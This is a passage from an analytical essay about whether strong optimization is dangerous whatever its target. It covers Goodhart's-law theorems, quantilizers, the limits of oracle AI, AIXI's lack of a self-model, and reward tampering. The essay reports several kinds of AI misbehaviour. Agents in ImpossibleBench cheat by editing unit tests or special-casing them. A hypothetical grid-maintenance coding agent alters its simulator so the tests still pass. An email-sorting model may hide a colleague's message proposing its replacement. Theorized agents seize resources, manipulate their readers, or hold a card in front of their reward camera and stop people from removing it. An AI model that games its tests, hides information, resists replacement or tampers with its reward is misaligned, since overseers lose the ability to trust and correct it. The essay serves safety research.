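| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the middle row, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement.

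The loss in this table stops at 14.1, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. Utility then eventually ends up below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

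A case with two attributes shows why the first condition matters. The proxy includes x but not y, and x + y can be at most 10. If people value the plain sum x + y, the robot can trade y for x forever without making anyone worse off. But suppose each further loss of an attribute does more harm than the last, so that utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Utility is then about −0.01 when both attributes are 5, −148 when x is 15 and y is −5, and −22,000 when x is 20 and y is −10.

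The model's assumptions already include some of what the thesis needs. One is that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, as giving up farmland frees land for factories. Another is that the proxy always rewards more of something, so the theorem doesn't cover a target that stops counting factories after 60 units of land. Real attributes also often have a minimum value, and the theorem doesn't distinguish a minimum at which people are dead from one at which they are only bored by their video feed. It therefore supports premise 4 only where pursuing the target competes for something people can't live without.

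Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up remove the problem. In the first, the robot leaves every attribute the proxy doesn't mention as it was, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to build, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the second, the human revises the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the table, these are revenue and engagement at the start. In the middle row, all four attributes are tied, and the human switches the robot off.

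This second method guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world little between revisions, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. According to the means branch of the thesis, a strong agent would obstruct them.

### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer has to tell an agent before its objective is safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. A deontological objective scores actions, for example by how closely they match what a human would do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

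In the model, a true reward function gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know this function and maximizes a proxy instead. It knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. In the first, someone picks a policy without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The best expected true reward from such a policy is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

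In the second, the agent understands its environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximize the score an untrained network gives its camera images, and could rearrange the world into whatever produces high-scoring images. Marklund and colleagues call the best expected result of this kind the "primordial value". They expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

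A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a safety threshold, whether or not anyone dies. The threshold can be anywhere from the primordial value plus half its standard deviation up to the contemporary value. With a high threshold, an agent that makes things slightly worse than they were counts as catastrophic, while with a low one, only results about as bad as those of a randomly chosen goal count.

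Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. An untrained agent could hardly get a code change accepted, so the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can usually fix any one such failure once they know about it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

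### How much a safe objective has to contain

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward function if the agent is to reach the safety threshold:

information in bits ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the attainability. Take one exact outcome, and ask how likely an agent that knows its environment would be to bring it about if it tried. Average this over the environments the agent might be in, and use the outcome for which the answer is highest. D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If t is the safety threshold and b is the baseline term (the primordial value plus half its standard deviation), then:

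D = t × log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits. The attainability then decides whether the task is trivial or hopeless. A person who compares two outcomes and picks the better one provides at most one bit, so the minimum also translates into working time:

| Attainability | Minimum information | Time at one comparison per second |
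|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits | 3 seconds |
| One in a million | 2.33 million bits (0.29 megabytes) | 27 days |
| One in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) | 74,000 years |

Dividing by the attainability accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the attainability is one in ten, it is as if all outcomes were sorted at random into ten groups, only one of which is within reach. The agent will produce the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Since any of the ten groups could be the reachable one, the proxy's top-ranked outcome must be good enough in every group, which takes 2.33 bits per group. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan.

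An engineering team could supply everything in the second row, since 0.29 megabytes is less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits needed to pick out a good outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. Even a baseline term of one in a trillion would raise D only to about 19 bits, so nearly all of the difficulty has to come from the attainability.

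### Whether outcomes are that hard to attain

Exact outcomes plausibly have a tiny attainability, since an outcome for the coding agent is an entire history of prompts, data and logs, and no agent could count on producing one particular history. But people rarely care which exact history occurs. Exact histories matter in the theorem because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, someone who learned that a flood with 1,000 deaths is bad could conclude nothing about a flood with 1,001. In people's actual preferences, the values of different outcomes are related, and training on human comparisons can succeed only because of this.

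Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and prove a second version, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the easiest cell to reach. How much this helps the designer depends on how the outcomes within a cell are related. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a cell contains ten million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome in the cell 99.995% of the time, and the minimum falls back to 2.33 bits.

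They answer that if one outcome is attainable, similar outcomes probably are too. In the extreme case, where either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, the cell is exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome, and the large numbers apply again. They admit that outcomes are unlikely ever to divide exactly into such cells, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

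An agent could also nearly always reach some broad cells. One might be "the agent does nothing and life goes on much as before". If people value all the outcomes in that cell about equally, the bound no longer requires much information. A proxy that ranks the cell highest could even meet the definition of safety, because the threshold never exceeds the contemporary value. But an agent optimizing that proxy would be useless, so the more interesting cases are ambitious objectives such as curing cancer. Nobody has estimated how attainable the relevant cells are for those objectives.

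There is also a gap between the theorems and the systems that companies build. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective from a modern industrial pipeline. But developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system doesn't explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective once it is in use, which leaves open whether it behaves as if it did.

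### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Other theorems say nothing about resources or attainability. They treat the score that a proxy gives as the sum of two parts:

score = goal + error

Optimization here means keeping only the options with the highest scores. An option can score highly because it is good or because of a large error in its favour, and how good the selected options are depends on how common very large errors are. Errors have a light tail if extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly, as with the sizes of cities.

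When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, optimizing harder keeps raising the expected goal. If they have equal variance, the expected goal is half the score, so an option that scores 6 has an expected goal of 3 and one that scores 10 has an expected goal of 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between score and goal among the top options still shrinks towards zero in this case, but extremely slowly.

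El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work through an intermediate case, in which the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, strict selection raises the expected goal from 0.5 to about 0.9, and even stricter selection raises it no further. If the error averages 1, the expected goal never exceeds 0.58. They describe cases where further optimization achieves nothing as a weak form of Goodhart's law, and cases where it does harm as a strong form.

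Heavy tails can produce the strong form. Suppose there are a million plans whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's score equals its quality, except that one plan in a thousand gets an undeserved bonus of 10 points.

- The top 10% of plans by score have an average quality of 1.74.
- The top 1% have an average quality of 2.43.
- The top 0.1% are simply the thousand plans with the bonus, and their average quality is 0.

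If every error were 10 points, even stricter selection would help again, because the plans with that bonus would differ only in quality. When errors have a heavy tail, larger ones are always possible, and the search keeps finding them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for such cases: even if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

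### Staying close to the original model

Developers of language models already try to limit this problem. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. A penalty, usually based on the KL divergence, discourages the trained model from moving far from the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty is not guaranteed to work if the reward model's error has a heavy tail. A model can then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original, without being any more useful than the original.

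A model can raise its average reward by occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose that once in 10,000 times it gives an answer overrated by at least a million points, which raises its average reward by at least 100. If the original model had a one in a trillion chance of giving such an answer, as it might with a heavy tail, the change adds only about 0.0025 bits of KL divergence. With an exponential tail, the original chance would be e to the power of minus a million, and the same change would add about 144 bits.

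The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that the result is no better than the original model. The thousand plans with the bonus were likewise of average quality. An average result is disastrous only if average options are disastrous, and a language model's ordinary output isn't. For optimization to be dangerous rather than just wasted effort, the errors have to favour bad options in particular.

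Optimizing a proxy can lower the expected goal even when tails are light. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the goal and the proxy's error to depend on each other. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises without limit as the proxy score rises. If the error varies more, the paper's formula implies that the expected goal can fall. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that worse options tend to have more favourable errors. Each additional point of proxy score then lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. Something like this happens when the proxy and the goal compete for the same land.

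Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which options of little value tend to have the largest errors. Optimizing the score then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the goal becomes infinitely negative even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

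Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for highly rated nonsense found nothing extreme. If the models' errors were also independent of quality, optimizing harder should keep improving the answers. Experiments have found that further optimization eventually makes the answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are related to quality. They searched only a small part of the possible texts, so they can't rule out heavier tails.

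### Stopping before the maximum

If trouble starts only at high levels of optimization, an obvious remedy is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues prove a result in favour of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, with equal chances for each. It then shifts its choices towards policies with a higher proxy score. A number λ sets the optimization pressure:

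new chance of a policy ∝ old chance × e^(λ × proxy score)

As long as some of the starting policies might turn out better than others, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure with which the agent does better than the contemporary value, however little information the designer can supply.

A hypothetical example shows how optimization pressure matters. Among 10,000 policies, 5,000 are worth 0.5 and have a proxy score of 0. Another 4,999 are worth 0.7 and have a proxy score of 1. The last policy is worth 0, but an error gives it a proxy score of 10.

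| Pressure λ | Chance of the worthless policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.618 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.296 |
| 2 | 99.99% | less than 0.001 |

A little optimization pressure helps slightly, but four times as much is ruinous. The theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no way of finding them, and the improvement may be as small as the one in the table.

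*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results of this kind that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit the optimization of general-purpose AI on principle. The table illustrates the difficulty, since an observer who saw only the first two rows would have little reason to stop. But not knowing where the breaking point is doesn't show that it is near. Maier and colleagues also argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models, data and computing power are all limited. They count this shortfall as another source of error, but it also makes the theorems less applicable to real models, since most of the theorems describe systems that maximize their objective perfectly.

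### Quantilizers

The quantilizer limits optimization with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The abstract's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would take the most profitable action it could find. A quantilizer starts from a baseline of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random.

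No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. This gives a limit on the harm:

expected cost ≤ expected cost of the baseline ÷ q

If ordinary actions cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions causes one at most one time in 10,000. Picking from the top 0.01% raises the limit to one in 100, and picking from the top millionth raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Each bit of optimization power relative to the baseline can at most double the risk, so 6.6 bits multiply it by up to 100 and 20 bits by up to a million.

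This guarantee holds for both light and heavy tails, and even if the proxy overrates the worst actions. It requires only a safe baseline and a limit on how strictly the system selects. The guide *explained simply quantilizers* treats the percentage as a setting people can adjust to suit their risk tolerance, and describes quantilizers as still theoretical.

The guarantee is weakest for the tasks where people most want a powerful AI. If only one ordinary action in a trillion would lead to a cure for some disease, finding one takes about 40 bits of selection, and the limit on risk becomes meaningless unless the baseline is almost perfectly safe. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices, so a thousand separate choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a crash, carry a total risk of nearly 10%. A competitor who uses a maximizer may also earn more.

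### Which readings of the thesis gain support

None of these theorems supports the claim that every target is dangerous. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't cover the target of halting immediately, because that target doesn't always reward more of something. The large numbers from Marklund and colleagues don't apply to it either, because an agent can nearly always halt.

The primordial value describes what happens when an agent maximizes an unrelated reward function. Marklund and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that this value is low, because the great majority of outcomes are worth about nothing. This is the counting argument again, with the same uncertainty about how to count, so the low value adds no separate evidence that almost all targets are dangerous.

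The theorems most strongly support the reading of the thesis about useful targets. An objective that omits something people need can be beneficial under weak optimization and ruinous under strong optimization, even if the optimizer has no malice and no model of itself. This result holds only if the objective is fixed, always rewards more of what it includes, and competes with what it omits, and if optimization goes far enough. The argument fails if people revise the objective in time, so the theorems fit the version of the thesis in which the optimizer is stronger than the people who might correct it.

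The results are divided on whether danger comes from the amount of optimization or from its kind. The quantilizer's limit depends on the amount of optimization, measured against a safe baseline. But twenty bits of selection produce a better plan when the score's errors are small and independent, and may produce a disaster when the errors favour harmful plans.

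## Access to the world and open-ended actions

In the theorems about power, an agent has actions that can keep it running, and in the theorems about imperfect objectives, a robot can turn farmland into factories. Both sets of theorems assume that the optimizer can reach whatever matters to its target. The numbered argument makes this assumption in premise 2, that an optimizer's outputs change things outside its task, and in premise 3, that it can choose actions nobody listed in advance. Omohundro's chess robot meets both conditions, while an ordinary chess program with the same target meets neither.

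### What an optimizer searches and what its outputs affect

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* distinguishes the set of actions available to an optimizer from the set of outcomes those actions influence. The optimizer's beliefs about what each action would lead to connect the two, and these beliefs can leave out real effects. Suppose somebody wired a chess computer so that every rook move also opened a valve at a chemical plant. Its rook moves would release gas, but its search would still cover only board positions, so it would play those moves as often as before.

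An optimizer can also have large effects without searching. *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection processes, which search through possible outputs or plans, from control processes such as thermostats. A thermostat can change the temperature of a whole building without comparing any plans.

| | Outputs affect little outside the task | Outputs affect a lot outside the task |
|---|---|---|
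| **Search covers only the task** | Chess program | Program that times a dam's water releases to generate the most electricity |
| **Search covers the wider world** | Planner whose plans nobody reads | Agent that runs commands on a networked computer |

The dam program could drown people without representing them. If the largest releases also generate the most electricity, a more thorough search makes drownings more likely, just as Russell's optimizer pushes some variables to extremes. The planner whose plans nobody reads might find many ways to kill people but would harm nobody. An agent on a networked computer can look for ways of affecting people that improve its score, as the means branch describes. The ends branch requires only that a system's outputs have large enough effects.

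### A chess game and a short message

Suppose a chess player makes forty moves in a game and has about thirty legal moves to choose from each time. (Both are round numbers, and real games vary.) There are then 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, possible sequences of choices, and picking one of them takes:

40 × log₂ 30 ≈ 40 × 4.91 ≈ 196 bits

The player's choices can contribute at most 196 bits of optimization, measured against playing legal moves at random. Winning usually takes far less. If one random sequence of moves in a million would beat a particular opponent, a win takes about 20 bits.

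The message "Open all three floodgates" is 25 characters long, or 200 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. It could kill thousands of people if it reached a dam operator who trusted the sender, whereas a chess game ends with a recorded result.

Counting states of the world instead of positions on a board doesn't reduce the number of bits. The scoresheet is part of the world, so selecting one game out of 10⁵⁹ narrows the possible states of the world by the same factor. As with the shuffled cards, the number of bits doesn't measure how much the differences between those states matter to people.

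Each bit of selection by a quantilizer can at most double the baseline's risk, and the baseline's risk depends on what the outputs are connected to. If random legal moves have no chance of flooding a valley, that chance is still zero after 196 doublings. If random messages to the dam had a one in a trillion chance of causing a flood, about 40 bits of selection could make a flood nearly certain.

Yudkowsky didn't offer bits as a measure of danger. Replying to readers of *Measuring Optimization Power*, he said he didn't directly equate even intelligence with a number of bits "in an arbitrary domain". Another reader thought the post paid too little attention to the domain. Skill makes no difference at a fair roulette wheel, a little at blackjack and a great deal at chess, and some domains make certain desirable outcomes impossible. Domains can also rule out harmful outcomes. Ranking systems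 by bits alone would put the chess player level with the sender of the message.

### One target with different access

A good test of premises 2 and 3 would keep the target fixed and change only the available actions. In chess, that means comparing an engine limited to legal moves with a language model told to win and given access to the computer running the game. Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research published a study of such models in 2025. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites it as evidence that recent models exploit the rules of their tasks, but describes the chess setting as a toy.

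In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied access in a more ordinary task, writing software. They took programming problems that come with unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected result, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

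When agents could read and edit the tests for problems from realistic software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems whose tests expected one wrong result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems. The drop in cheating is unsurprising because an agent can hardly give the wrong answer a test expects without seeing the test.

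Read-only access is a better test of premise 3, because it removes one type of action and leaves the information in place. It restored the agents' performance on the solvable problems. It was particularly effective at preventing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It was less effective with models that wrote code to recognize a test and return the expected answer, because they needed only permission to submit code.

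Adding an action can also make a system safer. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the problems with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that exploitation became less common, but did not stop, when models had a way to give up. A system that can report an impossible task has an alternative to cheating, so danger depends less on how many actions are available than on which ones serve the target best.

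Changing the instructions while keeping the available actions the same made an even larger difference. On a simpler set of problems, where the models had no tools and could only submit code, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time when instructed to stop and point out any flawed test. A defender of the thesis could fairly say that the stricter prompt changed the target. But then the danger, or at least the misbehaviour, in these experiments depended on both target and access, and none of the cheating hurt anyone.

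A system with very few available actions can still affect something important to it. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model sorts a user's emails and can only recommend reading or ignoring each one. One email comes from a colleague who suggests replacing the model with a better email assistant. In a control version, the colleague suggests replacing the assistant in a different program. The researchers measure how much more often the model recommends ignoring the first email than the second.

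Each answer is a single bit, but it determines whether the user learns of a possible replacement. All the models tested exploited their instructions in most of the eight settings, but this result combines the settings and doesn't show how often models hid that particular email.

### Limits that leak

Designers sometimes wrongly think they have restricted an optimizer because they haven't noticed everything it can reach. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which this happened. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, searched for a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

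Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing a strong signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the board's copper tracks serving as an aerial. The signals only had to stay steady for the 2 milliseconds that the equipment measured them.

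Other circuits relied on other equipment in the room. One group stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them, because it had become part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. Nobody had listed radio waves or soldering irons as things a circuit could use, and nothing in the algorithm represented them. The algorithm tried real circuits and kept those that scored well, so anything that affected the score could affect the design.

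This is good evidence that an optimizer's reach can exceed its designer's description of it, even when the optimizer is not an agent and has little intelligence. But the circuits picked up radio signals from the room and did nothing notable to it, whereas premise 2 concerns an optimizer's effects on its surroundings. The unusual circuits were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by as much as 30%.

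Bird and Layzell name three conditions for building new sensors in this way. The device must be in the physical world, and its components must have no fixed functions and must respond to many features of their surroundings. A simulation fails these conditions because its programmer decides in advance how a device can interact with its environment. Engineers also usually try to insulate the parts of a machine from each other. An ordinary chess program compares simulated positions on digital hardware designed to ignore small electrical disturbances, so its search has far less opportunity to find unintended physical interactions than the evolution of the circuits did.

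A chess program's moves could in principle carry information to spectators. With 196 bits, the program could encode a message of 24 characters, or a shorter one if it also had to win. But nobody is trying to decode such a message, and a search through board positions cannot select moves for spelling one out. Making the program stronger at chess wouldn't change that. A system that modelled its audience might behave differently, but it would be using a different kind of search.

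### Answers that act through their readers

Many people have hoped to get the benefits of a powerful AI by restricting it to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an Oracle AI and argue that controlling even this narrow kind of AI is considerably challenging. The obvious difficulty is that people ask questions because they intend to use the answers. An answer can lead them to move money or start a building project, even if the system has no access to a bank account or construction equipment.

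The wiki entry *Oracle AI* describes an argument, close to Yudkowsky's, that an oracle is an optimization process because it has to pick out correct beliefs. That is true, but searching for correct beliefs about dams is different from searching for answers that cause people to open dams. An oracle's optimization makes it dangerous only if the effects of its answers influence which answers it gives.

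Optimizing for accuracy can be dangerous when predictions influence the events they describe. Suppose an oracle has to predict whether a bank will survive the week. If it predicts survival, the bank has a 95% chance of surviving. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. An oracle that takes its own influence into account therefore scores better by predicting failure and causing the bank to collapse. Training could produce the same result in a system that doesn't model its readers, if developers published its predictions during training and rewarded those that came true.

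*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes related worries from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or recommend changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. If the system's goal includes staying inside its box, its understanding of "inside" could change as it learns more. A restriction that the system interprets for itself, as in this last case, is weaker than a restriction on what its outputs can do.

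Designers could score the oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so that influencing a reader never improves its score. In the bank example, this removes the advantage of predicting failure. But it works only for questions whose answers people can check without acting on them. For example, designers can't score a design for a new drug until somebody makes and tests the drug.

Limiting the length of answers also helps, though information accumulates over many answers. A system limited to yes-or-no answers provides as much information in 200 of them as the 25-character message to the dam. The people asking still choose the questions, so they determine which options the answers can select between. Bostrom points out that they can also check answers to some mathematical problems easily. These restrictions lower the risk most when the questions are narrow, but narrow questions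 are likely to be less useful.

### Time horizons and unbounded targets

An optimizer can find an unintended way to score well in a short time and with a limited goal, although arguments for the thesis often imagine one that works for centuries and always seeks more of something. The evolved circuits needed only 2 milliseconds, and the programming agents only had to pass a finite set of tests. A single harmful action can also have consequences that last much longer than the task.

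Gathering resources is different because it is an investment. Suppose an agent produces one paperclip an hour, and spending an hour taking control of a second computer would double its rate. With T hours left, it can make T paperclips by carrying on, or 2 × (T − 1) if it takes the computer first. Taking it is worthwhile only if more than two hours remain. If the takeover needed a year, the agent would have to care about what happened more than two years later. A stronger system can finish the takeover sooner, so it can benefit from one even if its horizon is shorter.

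An upper limit on the target can also remove the reason to take the second computer, unless the agent keeps seeking more certainty, as Bostrom's agent does with its 32 paperclips. Premise 3 already covers these cases, because it fails when the benefits of further action arrive too late to count or when the target is already secure. A long horizon and an unbounded target are therefore common ways to make premise 3 true, and the argument doesn't need either as an extra premise. The ends branch relies on them more, because it mostly fails for bounded and local targets.

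### The least access the thesis needs

An optimizer can cause harm only if it has at least one output that someone or something responds to in a way that can injure people. It doesn't need a robot body or an internet connection. A single bit is enough if it controls a floodgate, and one-bit decisions can be as ordinary as the email assistant's.

The claim that strong optimization is dangerous "whatever its target" doesn't hold for a system with very narrow access to the world. A system that can only open or close a floodgate is dangerous if its target favours flooding the valley, but harmless if its target favours keeping the valley dry. Making the system stronger doesn't give it a third option. The fewer things an optimizer can do, the more its danger depends on its target and on what people have connected it to.

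Strong optimization can be dangerous for almost all targets, or for every useful target that people can specify, only if the system's outputs are flexible enough to serve many different aims. The weakest access that would allow this is probably a channel that carries arbitrary text or code to people or machines that act on it without reliably checking it. Through such a channel, a system can ask for money or run another program whether its target is counting digits of pi or making paperclips. Even one such channel makes the action space open-ended. Whether harmful uses of the channel serve the target better than harmless ones still depends on the target and on how people respond. A system that can only make legal chess moves lacks this access, but language-model agents that can run commands on networked computers often have it, and in 2026 some of them reached real systems outside their tests.

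## Whether the optimizer must model itself

A chess robot guards its off switch only if it recognizes that being switched off would end its games. Premise 7 of the numbered argument provides for this by assuming that the optimizer has a self-model. Only some of the basic AI drives depend on this premise.

| Drive | What the system has to represent | Needs a self-model? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Its later actions depend on a machine that could stop | Yes |
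| Preserving its goals | People could change the goals that guide its later actions | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Better code would improve its later decisions | Yes |
| Acquiring resources | Land, money or energy would raise the score | No |
| Removing obstacles | Something in the world is lowering the score | No |

A planning program for a paperclip company could recommend buying up farmland without representing the computer it runs on. It could treat the farmers as an obstacle because they occupy the land, but not because they might unplug the computer. Without premise 7, the means branch therefore keeps its argument about resources but loses most of its argument about interference. The ends branch is unaffected because it doesn't rely on the premise.

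### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Researchers have studied a very strong optimizer that lacks a self-model, though only on paper. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It sends out actions and receives observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula for its choices, which amounts to three steps:

1. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far.
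2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program that is 10 bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.
3. It works out which way of responding to future observations would earn the most reward on average across these programs, and takes the first action.

No computer could run AIXI, even with unlimited memory. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. For the same reason, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI can't correctly represent a world that contains a second AIXI.

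Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a video game player, who can press buttons and watch the screen but isn't part of the game. Wyeth and Hutter likewise call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because it assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite the rule it acts by.

Suppose an AIXI-like system can earn 100 points by running a factory. There is a 10% chance that a fire will destroy its computer tomorrow, before it has earned anything, and installing a sprinkler to prevent this would lower its score by 1 point. If the system's model includes its dependence on the computer, it expects 90 points without the sprinkler and 99 with it, so it installs the sprinkler. If the model predicts that the system will go on acting whatever happens to the computer, it expects 100 points without the sprinkler and 99 with it,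 so it doesn't. Critics call this the anvil problem, after the worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens.

Hutter doubts the problem would matter in practice. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *the problem with aixi*, he expects an agent to form a self-model by watching itself through its own camera, much as a person sees their own hand holding a pen. The commenter acknowledges that this model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces the agent's actions. Engineers could also give the agent negative rewards for minor damage, which would act like pain in animals. These measures are sensible, but the agent would still have to infer the effects of fatal damage from minor damage, because it could not survive fatal damage to learn from it.

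AIXI can also avoid destruction without modeling itself. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies. They found that rescaling the rewards can turn an agent from suicidal to "dogmatically self-preserving". For example, if the agent counts death as zero reward forever and its ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, it does best to die at once. Adding 2 to every ordinary reward makes staying alive better. Such an agent only needs to expect that certain actions would end its observations, which is much less than premise 7 requires.

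Attempts to put AIXI inside its world have had mixed success. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version that treats its own actions as products of the same rules as its observations. They proved that with some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns even a world that returns each action as the next reward. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. A mathematical correction lets it learn any deterministic world. Another version, reflective AIXI, can represent agents like itself, but it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

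A self-model can even interfere with an agent's decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. Calculating what would happen if it took the $10 then requires dividing zero by zero. People take the $10 without difficulty, so the problem is a gap in the theory. It doesn't protect against real systems, which can act using rough models of themselves.

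### Interfering with the reward

Hutter also co-wrote *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which predicts a much more defensive agent. The paper argues that an advanced agent would interfere with the process that delivers its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

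The agent now has two explanations of its reward, the state of the world and the number in front of the camera, and everything it has seen fits both. It could test which is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens. If the reward goes up, the agent does best by keeping the card there and stopping people from removing it.

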